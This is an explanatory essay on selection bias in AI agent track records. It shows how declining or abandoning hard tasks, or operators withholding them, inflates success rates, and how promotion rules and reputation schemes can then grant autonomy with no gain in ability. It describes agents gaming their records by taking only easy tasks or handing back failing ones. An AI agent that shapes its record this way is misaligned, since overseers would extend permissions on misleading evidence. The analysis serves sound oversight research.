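# Selection bias in AI agent track records when agents or operators choose the tasks

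## How choosing tasks changes a success rate

Selection bias in an AI agent's track record is the difference between its recorded success rate and the rate it would reach if it attempted every task available to it. The bias arises because the tasks an agent attempts often differ from those it doesn't attempt. An agent can build up a long run of successes without getting any better at the work if it takes easy tasks and hands back hard ones, or if its owners send it only tasks they expect it to manage. Statisticians know the problem from surveys, where the people who answer differ from the people who don't, and most of their mathematics applies to agents without change. The bias matters for agents because several recent proposals would use past results to decide how much an agent may do without asking anyone.

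### Agents, operators and permissions

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, defines AI agents as AI systems "that can achieve complex goals autonomously". Most current agents consist of a language model with tools that let it browse the web, call a company's internal software or run commands on a server. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) stresses that such an agent takes actions as well as writing text for a person to review. It may, for example, delete a database record or submit a regulatory form.

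The operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and chooses its tasks, must decide how far the agent may act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that this is a deliberate design decision and does not follow automatically from what the agent can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, "hands on", a person calls the agent for single, local tasks. At the third, "eyes on", the agent carries out multi-step tasks while a person watches and can interrupt or reverse them. At the highest, "mind off", people set the policy and boundaries beforehand and the agent runs within them.

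A permission scheme is a set of rules that widens or narrows what an agent may do without approval, and a promotion rule is the test a track record must pass before the agent gets more permissions. The usual analogy is with a new employee, who starts with supervised or reversible work and gets more responsibility after sustained evidence of good judgement; *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this analogy explicitly. Users already do something like this without a written rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users approved every action in advance in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%, according to the summary reposted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals.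 The experienced users had gained their experience on tasks they chose to hand over.

An agent's track record is the list of tasks it attempted and their outcomes, kept by whoever judges the agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe a fairly detailed version, a tamper-proof ledger that records whether each completed task succeeded, how much time and computing power it used, whether the agent kept to its deadlines and constraints, and how good the client judged the result to be. In their scheme, agents with a poor reputation face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a good one work with little intervention. They note that an agent could inflate its reputation "by only accepting simple, low-risk tasks". A tamper-proof ledger does not prevent this, because its entries can all be true and still leave out the tasks the agent turned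 down.

### A hundred tasks

An agent's offered tasks are all the tasks it could have received in a period, whether or not it attempted them. A declined task is an offered task that the agent did not carry out, because it refused, deferred or escalated the task or because the operator sent it elsewhere. The attempt rate is the share of offered tasks that the agent attempted. The recorded success rate is successes divided by attempted tasks. The full success rate is the rate the agent would have if it attempted every offered task. Usually nobody has observed this rate.

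Suppose an operator has 100 tasks to offer, 60 easy and 40 hard, and that the agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If it attempts everything, it can expect 57 successes on the easy tasks and 16 on the hard ones, so its full success rate is 73%.

Suppose the same agent declines 35 of the 40 hard tasks. It attempts 60 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, and can expect to succeed at 57 of the easy tasks and 2 of the hard ones. Its success rate is then 59 out of 65, or 91%. The agent's ability hasn't changed, only its task mix, which is the shares of easy and hard tasks among those it attempted. If promotion required a 90% success rate, the agent would now qualify, though it would not have in the first case.

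### The general formula

The example is an instance of a short identity. Number the offered tasks, and for each one let A equal 1 if the agent attempted it and 0 if not. Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds if it attempts the task. Averaged over all offered tasks, A gives the attempt rate, a, and p gives the full success rate, F. The recorded success rate R, leaving luck aside, is the sum of p over the attempted tasks divided by their number, which is the same as the average of A × p divided by a. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

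R − F = (average of A × p) / a − F = (average of A × p − a × F) / a = Cov(A, p) / a

The term in brackets is by definition the covariance of A and p, which measures how much attempting a task goes together with a high chance of success. So the bias equals that covariance divided by the attempt rate. In the example, the average of A × p is 0.59 and a × F is 0.65 × 0.73, or 0.4745, so the covariance is 0.1155. Dividing by 0.65 gives 0.178, the 18-point gap between 73% and 91%.

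Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the same identity for survey averages and stressed that it is algebraic and holds regardless of why some values went unrecorded. It does assume that the recorded values are correct. If a grader marks a failed task as a success, that introduces an error separate from the one caused by task selection.

Meng then rewrites the covariance to express the bias as the product of three factors: the correlation between a value and whether it is recorded, √((1 − a)/a), and the spread of the values. If the hundred outcomes turn out exactly as expected, these factors are about 0.55, 0.73 and 0.44. A correlation of 0.55 is very large by survey standards. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 election survey and supporting Donald Trump. That was enough to make some 2.3 million responses no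 more informative than a random sample of about 400, partly because the responses covered only 1% of voters. An agent that picks its own tasks can easily produce a stronger correlation than the survey's, since it may have a fair idea of which tasks it will fail.

The covariance is zero when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, so the record stays accurate whichever tasks it declines. In real work, the chance of success usually varies between tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found, in step-by-step logs of agents on a range of test sets, that success rates fell sharply as tasks grew more complex, even in software engineering, where agents do best.

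The sign of the covariance gives the direction of the bias. If the agent declines 35 tasks drawn at random, whether it attempts a task is unrelated to how easy the task is, and the covariance is zero on average. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (Kim and Wang, 2018) gives the error that remains by chance in this case. With these numbers, that error is typically about 3 points, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the agent skips easy tasks, the covariance is negative and the record understates the agent's ability. This could happen when an operator gives routine jobs to a simple script and uses the agent only for what the script can't do.

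| What the agent declines | Easy tasks attempted | Hard tasks attempted | Expected successes | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 73 | 73% |
| 35 hard tasks | 60 | 5 | 59 | 91% |
| 35 tasks at random (on average) | 39 | 26 | 47.5 | 73% |
| 35 easy tasks | 25 | 40 | 39.8 | 61% |

At the same attempt rate, an agent can have a success rate of 61% or 91% depending on which tasks it attempts. This can also make comparisons between agents misleading. A better agent, which succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, would show a success rate of only 68% if its operator withheld some of the easy tasks.

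A longer record does not remove the bias. Meng describes the problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If every number in the example were 100 times larger, the agent would have 5,900 successes in 6,500 attempts. The usual margin of error would fall from about 7 points to 0.7, and the interval would narrow around 91%, but the full success rate would still be 73%.

### What the record establishes by itself

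An operator who sees only the 65 outcomes and knows that there were 35 more tasks can still be certain that the full success rate is between 59% and 94%. The rate would be 59% if the agent had failed all 35 and 94% if it had succeeded at all of them. The operator cannot narrow this range from the record alone.

Economists call these worst-case bounds. Molinari (2020) illustrates them in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* with a case in which researchers interview a sample of homeless people and return six months later to learn who has found a home, but can trace only some of them. Manski (2026) shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the width of the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 35 points, and that a larger sample doesn't narrow them because missing outcomes increase along with observed ones.

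For a promotion rule, the lower bound on the full success rate matters most. It equals the attempt rate times the recorded success rate, so an agent that attempts 65% of its offered tasks can't prove a full success rate above 65%, even if every attempt succeeds. To prove 90%, it would need something like 95% success on 95% of the tasks. Calculating the bound requires a count of the declined tasks. If the log records only attempts, the attempt rate is unknown, and 59 successes in 65 attempts are compatible with almost any full success rate.

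To get a single number from the bounds, an operator has to assume something about the declined tasks. Treating the 91% as the agent's general success rate means assuming that it would have done just as well on the tasks it declined. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Molinari adds that the data can never refute it, because the outcomes that might do so are the missing ones. A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. If the operator assumes only that the declined tasks were no easier for the agent than the attempted ones, the upper bound falls from 94% to 91% and the lower bound stays at 59%. That assumption seems safe if the agent avoids hard tasks, but not if the operator sends easy tasks elsewhere.

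People judging by eye tend to make the strong assumption without noticing. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, Esponda and Vespa (2015) had laboratory subjects vote in each of 100 rounds for a risky project or a safe one. Two computer programs also voted, the majority decided, and subjects learned whether the risky project was good only if it went ahead. In one version, the programs' votes were unrelated to the project's quality. In the other, they tended to favour good projects, so the risky projects that went ahead were better than average. Subjects in both versions followed the success rate they had observed, and in the second they chose the risky project too often. Essentially nobody corrected fully for the selection, which they could have done by counting only the rounds in which their own vote was decisive. The median subject gave those rounds about three times the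 weight of the others, which helped a little. Subjects could at least see every round in which the risky project had not gone ahead, whereas an operator with only a log of attempts cannot see which tasks were passed over.

### Where selection enters

In the example, all the selection came from the agent refusing hard tasks. In practice, tasks can drop out at five points, several of which the operator controls.

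1. Which tasks exist. Somebody decides what to write up as a task at all. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) gathered published results on ten benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and found that the median failure rate across agents ran from 27.2% on one (SWE-bench Verified) to 76.7% on another (CORE-Bench Hard). Different agents took the different tests, so the tasks may not explain the whole spread, but it is a very large one. Selection at this point changes the full success rate itself, because that rate refers to whatever pool of tasks the operator has drawn up. The covariance formula cannot detect it.

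2. Which tasks the operator routes to the agent. Sometimes software does the routing. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) tests a system in which agents of different sizes compete for each task. As the auction's memory of earlier tasks grew, the smallest agent won a rising share of them, while the share of an agent more than three times its size gradually fell. The task mix behind each agent's record can shift over time in such a system. Human users shift it too: The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on the Anthropic study, mentions more ambitious assignments from experienced users among the likely reasons why Claude Code now works alone for longer. That would pull a success rate down even as the agent improved.

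3. Which tasks the agent declines. It may refuse outright, put the task off, or escalate it to a person.

4. Which tasks it abandons midway. This form of selection is more efficient than declining at the outset, because by then the agent has seen how the work is going. Suppose it starts all 100 tasks, heads for failure on 27, and hands back 20 of those before the end. If the log files them as "returned" instead of "failed", the record shows 73 successes in 80, which is again 91%. It took 35 refusals to produce that figure and only 20 withdrawals. Stopping partway is common enough to matter: on the most complex tasks, by the summary on CFA UK's site, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Most such pauses presumably end with the agent going back to work, but a log needs a rule for the ones that don't.

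5. Which results anyone reports. Leaving 20 of the 27 failures out of the report has the same effect as handing them back. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a version inside the agent itself, where a memory that stores only successes leads the agent to overestimate its own chances. The tutorial recommends keeping complete logs of successes and failures.

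### Selection that labels reveal, and selection within a label

An operator can correct some of this bias using information already in the log. Suppose the log labels every task "easy" or "hard", including the declined ones. The agent succeeded on 57 of the 60 easy tasks it attempted and 2 of the 5 hard ones. Applying those two rates to the full pool of 60 easy and 40 hard tasks gives 73%, the correct success rate.

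Survey researchers routinely weight answers to correct for differences in who responds. In one example from the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), women were more likely than men to answer a 2005 American survey on adult education, and weighting the answers by sex resolved the problem. In another, weighting could not work because people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, even within demographic groups. Surveys therefore overstate volunteering, and more so as response rates fall. Giving more weight to young men, for example, does not help if the young men who answered are the ones who volunteer.

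Agents can produce the second situation just as easily. Suppose the 40 "hard" tasks are of two kinds, 20 on which the agent succeeds 60% of the time and 20 on which it succeeds 20% of the time. The average is still 40% and the full success rate still 73%. But the agent can tell the two kinds apart, even though both are labeled "hard". If its 5 hard attempts all come from the easier kind, it can expect 3 successes, and its record would be 60 successes in 65 attempts, or 92%. Weighting by label now lowers this to 81%, which is still 8 points too high.

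Kim and Wang state that weighting succeeds only if, among cases with the same label, whether a case was recorded does not depend on its outcome. Sverchkov, in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, written at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, observes that in many practical situations it does, even after accounting for everything known about the people surveyed. There is little reason to expect agents' records to meet the condition, because an agent reads the whole task before it declines, while the label is often a single word chosen in advance. Granting autonomy separately for each skill, as *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes, keeps easy skills from raising the score on hard ones but does not show which tasks the agent took on within a skill.

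Finer labels would help, but they would leave fewer attempts under each label. Even in the simple example, the estimate for hard tasks is based on only 5 attempts. The agent succeeded on two of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on hard tasks runs from about 5% to 85%, which puts the full success rate between 59% and 91%. If the agent had declined all 40 hard tasks, there would be no hard-task results to weight. Better evidence about the declined tasks requires attempting some of them, ideally a random sample.

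### When declining is the right decision

An agent may decline tasks for reasons other than looking good. In the example, the agent would have failed about 21 of the 35 hard tasks it declined and succeeded at 14. Declining them probably hurt the operator if a failure means a badly worded draft, but may have helped a great deal if it means a deleted database.

*Designing for Doubt* argues that current evaluations give agents the wrong incentive. An agent that guesses a missing parameter and happens to be right scores well, while one that stops to ask may score poorly or not be counted. The paper calls this incentive to proceed without the missing information "compliance bias". It proposes "informed abstention" instead, in which the agent blocks its next action, identifies what is missing and finds a way to obtain it before continuing.

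A record that counts only successes handles refusals badly. If the operator scores all 35 refusals as failures, the agent's success rate falls to 59%, lower than if it had guessed on those tasks. If the operator leaves them out, the rate is 91%, which describes fairly well how the agent does on the tasks it accepts. That may be all the operator needs, provided the new permission lets the agent keep declining tasks as before and the offered tasks stay much the same. If the permission instead has the agent handle the whole queue without supervision, the agent will also have to attempt tasks like the 35 it refused, and its expected success rate across the queue is 73%.

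## Promotion rules that count successes and corrections

A promotion rule grants an agent permissions based on its track record, so a bias in the record carries over to the permissions. In June 2026, Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of the company Pheo gave a formula for such a rule in *The Digital Apprentice*. If we apply it to the agent from the 100-task example, a change in the task mix alone can earn the agent a promotion.

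### How the Digital Apprentice rule works

The rule promotes skills one at a time through four tiers. At the entry tier, the agent watches people work and produces nothing. At the sandbox tier, it writes drafts in isolation and a person reviews all of them. At the draft tier, its outputs are candidates for real use, but a person approves each one before it has any outside effect. At the autonomous tier, the agent carries out the skill by itself and a person steps in only for exceptions. Moving from the entry tier to the sandbox takes only a person's authorisation after a period of observation, but the two later promotions involve a test.

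The test divides the agent's outputs for a skill into windows of N consecutive outputs that don't overlap. A window's correction rate, ρ, is the number of outputs that a person had to correct, divided by N. The skill moves up a tier if the current window satisfies all of these:

1. Improvement: ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier. Weber and Taneja chose a gap of three to allow for normal variation.
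2. Limit: ρ is no higher than a fixed limit, which the operator has to choose.
3. Quality score: if the operator has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the window's outputs must reach an acceptable score.
4. Authorisation: a person has explicitly approved the promotion, and the system has a record of it.

The system automatically lowers a skill's tier if the correction rate rises above a separate demotion limit, or if the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs gets too high. The skill must then pass the whole test again, with a new authorisation.

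The improvement, limit and quality conditions use only outputs. A declined task has no output, so the rule does not record it, and it can't raise the correction rate or take up a place in the window.

### Promotion without any gain in ability

Suppose the example agent is at the draft tier, each window holds 100 outputs, the limit is 10% and there is no automatic scorer. Suppose also that the reviewer corrects every failure and nothing else. The agent fails on 5% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, so if h is the share of hard tasks among its attempts, the expected correction rate is

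ρ = 0.05 × (1 − h) + 0.60 × h = 0.05 + 0.55h

The offered tasks stay 60% easy and 40% hard throughout, but the agent declines more of the hard ones in each window.

| Window | Hard tasks as a share of attempts | Expected correction rate | Offered tasks needed to get 100 outputs | Hard tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 27% | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15% | 13% | 142 | 42 |
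| 4 | 8% | 9% | 153 | 53 |

The correction rate in window 4 is 9%, which meets both conditions because it is below the 10% limit and the 27% rate three windows earlier. The agent may now act alone if a person signs the authorisation, although its ability is the same as in window 1. It declined about 120 tasks over the four windows, and the only sign of this is that the later windows took longer to fill.

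With 100 outputs, the number of corrections in window 4 would typically differ by chance from the expected nine by two or three, so the agent would meet the limit about two times in three. If it missed, it could try again in the next window. An agent that attempted the full mix would expect 27 corrections and would almost never have 10 or fewer.

An agent that needed corrections on a steady 3% of outputs would meet the improvement condition only by luck, in slightly under half of windows, because its record has no trend. An agent whose tasks are getting easier meets it without difficulty. An automatic scorer wouldn't help much, because it would grade the same 100 outputs.

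The table would look the same if the operator, and not the agent, held back the hard tasks.

### When the hard tasks come back

If the operator responds to the promotion by giving the agent the whole queue, including the hard tasks, the failure rate goes back to 27%. Suppose the demotion limit is 20%, an illustrative figure, and the system monitors the latest 100 outputs, as *The Digital Apprentice* allows. At promotion, those outputs come mostly from easy tasks, and their correction rate is 9%. The rate climbs as new tasks replace old ones and passes 20% after about 60 tasks. By then the agent has failed on about 16 tasks that nobody approved beforehand, while its record at promotion would have suggested fewer than 6.

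Demotion does work in this run, but only after real failures that someone notices. A person looks at every output at the draft tier but only at exceptions at the autonomous tier. If people catch fewer than about three-quarters of the failures, the correction rate settles below 20% and this trigger never fires.

Hard tasks may also return gradually. A demotion limit on the rate itself, like the one here, would still react, though late. Rules that look for a sudden fall can miss a gradual one. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy that cuts an agent's authority only when a readiness score, which combines trust, stability and risk, drops sharply in a single step. When the score fell all at once, the agent held more authority than its score supported for an average of 0.8 out of 20 time steps. When the same fall took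 5 to 20 steps, the agent held too much authority for between 15.9 and 18.9 of the 20 steps. Under a policy that waited for three consecutive low scores, it did so for about 10 steps in both cases, which was worse for the sudden fall but better for the gradual one. The simulation used synthetic signals and no real agents, but the mechanism is simple enough that I expect it to carry over to them.

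Demotion can also make the next promotion easier. The bad window becomes a baseline, so when the agent goes back to mostly easy tasks, the rule counts the change as improvement. The new authorisation is then the main obstacle to repeating the cycle.

### What the safeguards catch

Separate tiers for each skill would stop this promotion only if the operator had defined easy and hard tasks as different skills in advance. The skill for hard tasks would then have a correction rate of 60% and would stay at the draft tier.

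The uncertainty trigger could act sooner than the correction rate because it doesn't need any failures. It would help most if the returning tasks looked unfamiliar. A small pilot by Weber and Taneja offers some evidence that a system can detect a change in incoming work. They moved an agent's requests to a new topic and had a language model score its answers on six aspects of quality. The average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for actionability, or whether an answer gave a clear and realistic next step, was only 0.770. An operator watching only the average could easily have missed the problem. But hard tasks needn't involve a new topic, and the example agent had already seen 40 hard tasks in window 1. The pilot also used only 40 to 60 prompts per condition and did not test the promotion rule.

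Human authorisation may be the best protection, since a person who knew about the 53 declined tasks in window 4 could refuse to sign. Under the rule, that person sees a falling correction rate but no count of declined tasks, so they would have to learn about the declined tasks some other way.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge a different weakness. A low correction rate can mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. In the example, if the reviewer caught fewer than about 37% of failures, the correction rate on the full mix would be under 10% even with no tasks declined.

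Reviewers can miss even obvious dangers when they approve an agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers and, once per session, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These results may overstate inattention, because the testers weren't working on their own code and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. People may also read finished work more carefully than single commands, since users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval. Even so, a correction rate from a tired reviewer is weak evidence for promoting an agent.

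Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, in which the operator plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds a third of them, the true failure rate is probably about three times the correction rate, provided the planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. Seeded checks don't account for declined tasks, so the agent would still pass even if the reviewer corrected all nine or so failures in window 4.

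### Reputation that travels between clients

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, consider a more open setting, in which agents work for many clients and carry a reputation from one to the next. For routine, reversible work, an agent whose reputation score is above a threshold can hold standing permissions. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, even a high-scoring agent has access only for the length of the task and may also need a person's approval. If the score drops suddenly, the system revokes the agent's access. That trigger could have the same trouble with gradual decline as the simulated policy.

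They compare three ways to build a reputation. The first is the tamper-proof ledger mentioned earlier. They warn that an agent can game it by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The second is a "web of trust", in which other agents and organisations issue signed credentials for particular abilities, such as translating legal documents. The third scores how an agent works, including how clear its reasoning is and whether it follows safety protocols.

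Tomašev and colleagues suggest that credentials could overcome the ledger's weakness. After checking a task, the client issues a signed statement that the agent "successfully completed Task T on Date D to Specification S", so a failed task earns no credential. If every success in the 100-task example earned one, the agent that attempts everything would collect 73 credentials, and the agent that declines 35 hard tasks would collect 59. A client who simply counted credentials would prefer the first agent, so agents would no longer gain by declining tasks. But the credentials would not show the first agent's 27 failures. To get a success rate, the client would have to go back to the ledger, where the selective agent again looks better, with 59 successes in 65 attempts compared with 73 in 100.

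Credentials are more useful than a single score to a client with a specific hard task in mind. If the specifications show which tasks were hard, the client can see that one agent has 16 credentials for hard tasks and the other has 2. This comparison fails when the specification is too coarse, for example if "legal translation" covers both a one-page letter and a merger agreement. Neither the ledger nor the credentials record declined tasks, and the scores for working methods measure how an agent carries out tasks it has accepted.

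The proposed payment rules could encourage selection. An agent puts up a financial stake before starting a task, and an agent that defaults may have to cover the extra cost of hiring a replacement. This should discourage agents from abandoning tasks midway, but it also makes hard tasks riskier to bid on. Because clients advertise tasks openly, the market could in principle count the ones each agent passed up. Someone would first have to decide which tasks count as offered to a given agent, since an agent that never bids on tax work isn't necessarily avoiding it.

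*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) develops the idea of separate reputations further by giving each agent a "reputation card" for each type of work. The card shows the agent's success rate, how recent the results are and how rigorously they were checked. In the paper's example, one agent has succeeded on 92% of 500 debugging tasks, and another on 85% of 30 security audits that experts reviewed by hand. For a new security audit, the system ignores the debugging record and favours the second agent. That seems right, but a card doesn't separate simple audits from difficult ones or list the audits an agent chose not to bid on.

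The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on autonomy levels proposes a certificate based on tests by an outside body, so the agent can't choose its tasks. In one possible procedure, the agent first attempts a set of benchmark tasks with no help. If it falls short of the required success rate, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it reaches that rate, and the amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. An agent that hands back hard tasks therefore gets a lower level instead of a record with fewer failures. The procedure can take up to five rounds, and the result applies to an operator's own work only if the benchmark resembles that work.

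### Schemes for use inside a company

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also assigns trust levels to individual skills. The four levels are "shadow", where the agent drafts actions but never executes them; "assist", where a person approves each draft; "autonomous-sampled", where the agent acts and a person checks a sample; and "full", where the agent acts freely and any audit comes afterwards. A sales agent could assess new leads at the full level while its contract negotiation stays at shadow. Only a person can raise a level, but a fixed program outside the language model's control can lower one after a severe decline.

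Larsen and Moghaddam otherwise leave open how outcomes should move a skill between levels. This avoids building in a flawed formula, but whoever decides on a promotion still has to interpret the results. Their design logs outcomes but not declined tasks, and they acknowledge that they have not fully specified how agents should escalate unfamiliar goals. They also suggest judging a first deployment mainly by how quickly it reaches full autonomy, checked against how often performance declines or the company has to reverse a change. That measure gives a manager a reason to start the agent on easy work and keep it there. The shadow level could produce better evidence, because an agent can draft an answer to a hard task without the draft taking effect.

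Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets numerical limits. Before an agent may act without approval, people must have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations over four weeks. The top level requires more than 99% accuracy and eight weeks without a critical incident. Security tests, evidence of business value and sign-off by named people are also required. These limits would stop the example agent, which reaches only 95% even if it declines every hard task. The better agent from the earlier comparison succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, for a success rate of 79% across all tasks. It would still expect to pass the 95% limit as long as hard tasks made up less than about 6% of its recommendations. None of the conditions requires counting the cases in which the agent made no recommendation.

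In a working system, it may be unclear whether the denominator includes escalated tasks. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. One agent screens each incident and decides whether the system can handle it, and others pass incidents to people when their confidence is low. Promotion depends partly on the "percentage of incidents resolved correctly without human intervention". In the 100-task example, that would be 59% if escalated incidents count in the total and 91% if they don't. Malik reports a rate above 90% for well-understood types of failure, but a manager can learn little from it about the unusual ones. The system records escalations as a separate outcome, so the operator could calculate both figures. Other promotion measures include how often people override the agents and how often the system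 undoes a repair. Both rates would tend to fall if the agents escalated more of the difficult incidents.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) goes furthest in recording work that never reaches the AI. Every item on a team's task list must carry one of four autonomy tiers or the label "AI-restricted", meaning the team has ruled out using AI for it. Promotion takes three, five or eight work cycles, depending on the tier, with an error rate below a set limit and no critical errors. Any team member can trigger a demotion. The promotion test uses only the error rate, but the labels would let a team work out how much it had withheld. In Bara's invented example of a software team, the restricted item is a security review, so a manager could see that the AI's record contains no evidence about that kind of work. The team assigns labels during planning, so a task the AI accepts and later hands back would need a separate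 entry. Bara has not yet tested the framework with real teams.

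## AI models that decide which tasks to accept

How much an agent can inflate its own record by declining tasks depends on how well it can predict which ones it is likely to fail. If it declined tasks at random, its record would still be accurate on average.

### Predicting success before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave language models 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model for the probability that it would solve a task in one attempt, and in separate runs had it attempt the tasks.

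They measured two properties of the predictions. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the true one. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate the tasks a model solves from those it fails. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model can do badly on one property and well on the other. For example, if a model solves half its tasks, and gives 95% to each of those and 85% to each of the rest, it is overconfident but discriminates perfectly.

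Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger GPT and Llama models were no better than their predecessors on either measure. Claude models improved on both, but most were still worse than several GPT and Llama models at distinguishing the two kinds of task.

An agent can distort its record even if it only weakly distinguishes the tasks it would solve from those it would fail. The earlier agent would succeed at 73 of 100 tasks. Suppose it declines the 35 to which it gives the lowest estimates, and its estimates for the tasks it would solve and the tasks it would fail follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.6 would then raise its recorded success rate to 77%, 0.7 to 82% and 0.8 to 86%. It would need an AUROC of almost 0.9 to reach the 91% in the original example.

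### Accepting and declining paid work

Predictions affect a record only if the model acts on them. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1 and declining cost nothing. Before each decision, the model could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers used only tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all offers were solvable. On average, a model that accepted everything would break even, while one that accepted only the solvable tasks would earn 50 cents per offer.

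Suppose a model earns $1 for each success, loses $1 for each failure, and earns nothing when it declines a task. If it would succeed on 50% of all offered tasks, its average profit per offer is exactly twice the covariance between attempting and succeeding, so profit directly measures selection. For example, if the model accepts half of its offers and earns an average of 20 cents per offer, it must succeed on 35% of all offers and fail on 15%, which gives it a recorded success rate of 70%.

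GPT 4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero, so its success rate was close to the true 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much choosier and was accepting about half by the fifth contract. It made better decisions than GPT 4.1 and its profits rose, but the gap between its success rate and its ability also grew, which made its success rate more misleading than GPT 4.1's.

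The models whose profits rose had barely improved at telling the tasks apart and had mostly just accepted fewer. At first, for example, the model that gives 95% to tasks it will solve and 85% to tasks it will fail accepts both kinds, because it is overconfident and expects to profit from either. Its record therefore includes its failures. If a few losses lead it to accept only tasks it rates at 90% or higher, the same estimates separate the tasks perfectly, and it then accepts only tasks it will solve.

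The experiment probably made sorting tasks easier than in a normal queue, because it left out tasks of middling difficulty. The instructions also urged the models to decline anything they weren't confident about. But the models had to decide without reasoning first, whereas working agents can usually reason before they decide. The newest models tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, so current agents may well choose better.

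### Stopping partway

An agent partway through a task should be better able to foresee failure and hand the task back in time. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which requires fixing a fault in a real software project. Ten models, including some reasoning models, estimated their chance of success after every step.

Most of the models got little better at predicting their own success as they worked. Only four were significantly better at telling which attempts would succeed after submitting their work than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models improved early on and then fell below their starting level, because they slowly became more confident about attempts that were going to fail. The reasoning models did no better than the others. The models only gave estimates and had no option to quit, but an agent that used estimates like these to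 decide when to quit would let many failing attempts run to the end, so withdrawing midway is a less reliable way to keep failures off a track record than it seems.

In 500,000 sessions of everyday use, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent can detect its own uncertainty to some extent, though Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

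Claude Code usually stopped for reasons that had little to do with doubts about its ability. In 35% of cases, it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results. It also asked for clarification of vague requests (13%), missing passwords or access (12%) and approval for an action (11%). Claude sorted the stops into these categories, so some may be misclassified.

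If an operator counts only tasks that an agent finishes without help, such pauses can still bias the record, but not by much. Suppose the agent from the 100-task example pauses on 10% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, and that within each group pausing is unrelated to whether it would succeed. That leaves 54 easy and 30 hard tasks, with an expected success rate of 75%, compared with 73% for the full set. This increase is much smaller than the 18 points added by declining 35 of the 40 hard tasks.

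### Models that guess and models that abstain

Newer models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer, at least on factual questions. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe a test that their company, Artificial Analysis, runs on leading models. The questions cover subjects such as law, health and software, and each has a short, exact answer. The model has no search tools and is told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

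The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a hallucination rate of 100%, though only 10% of its answers are wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The October figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

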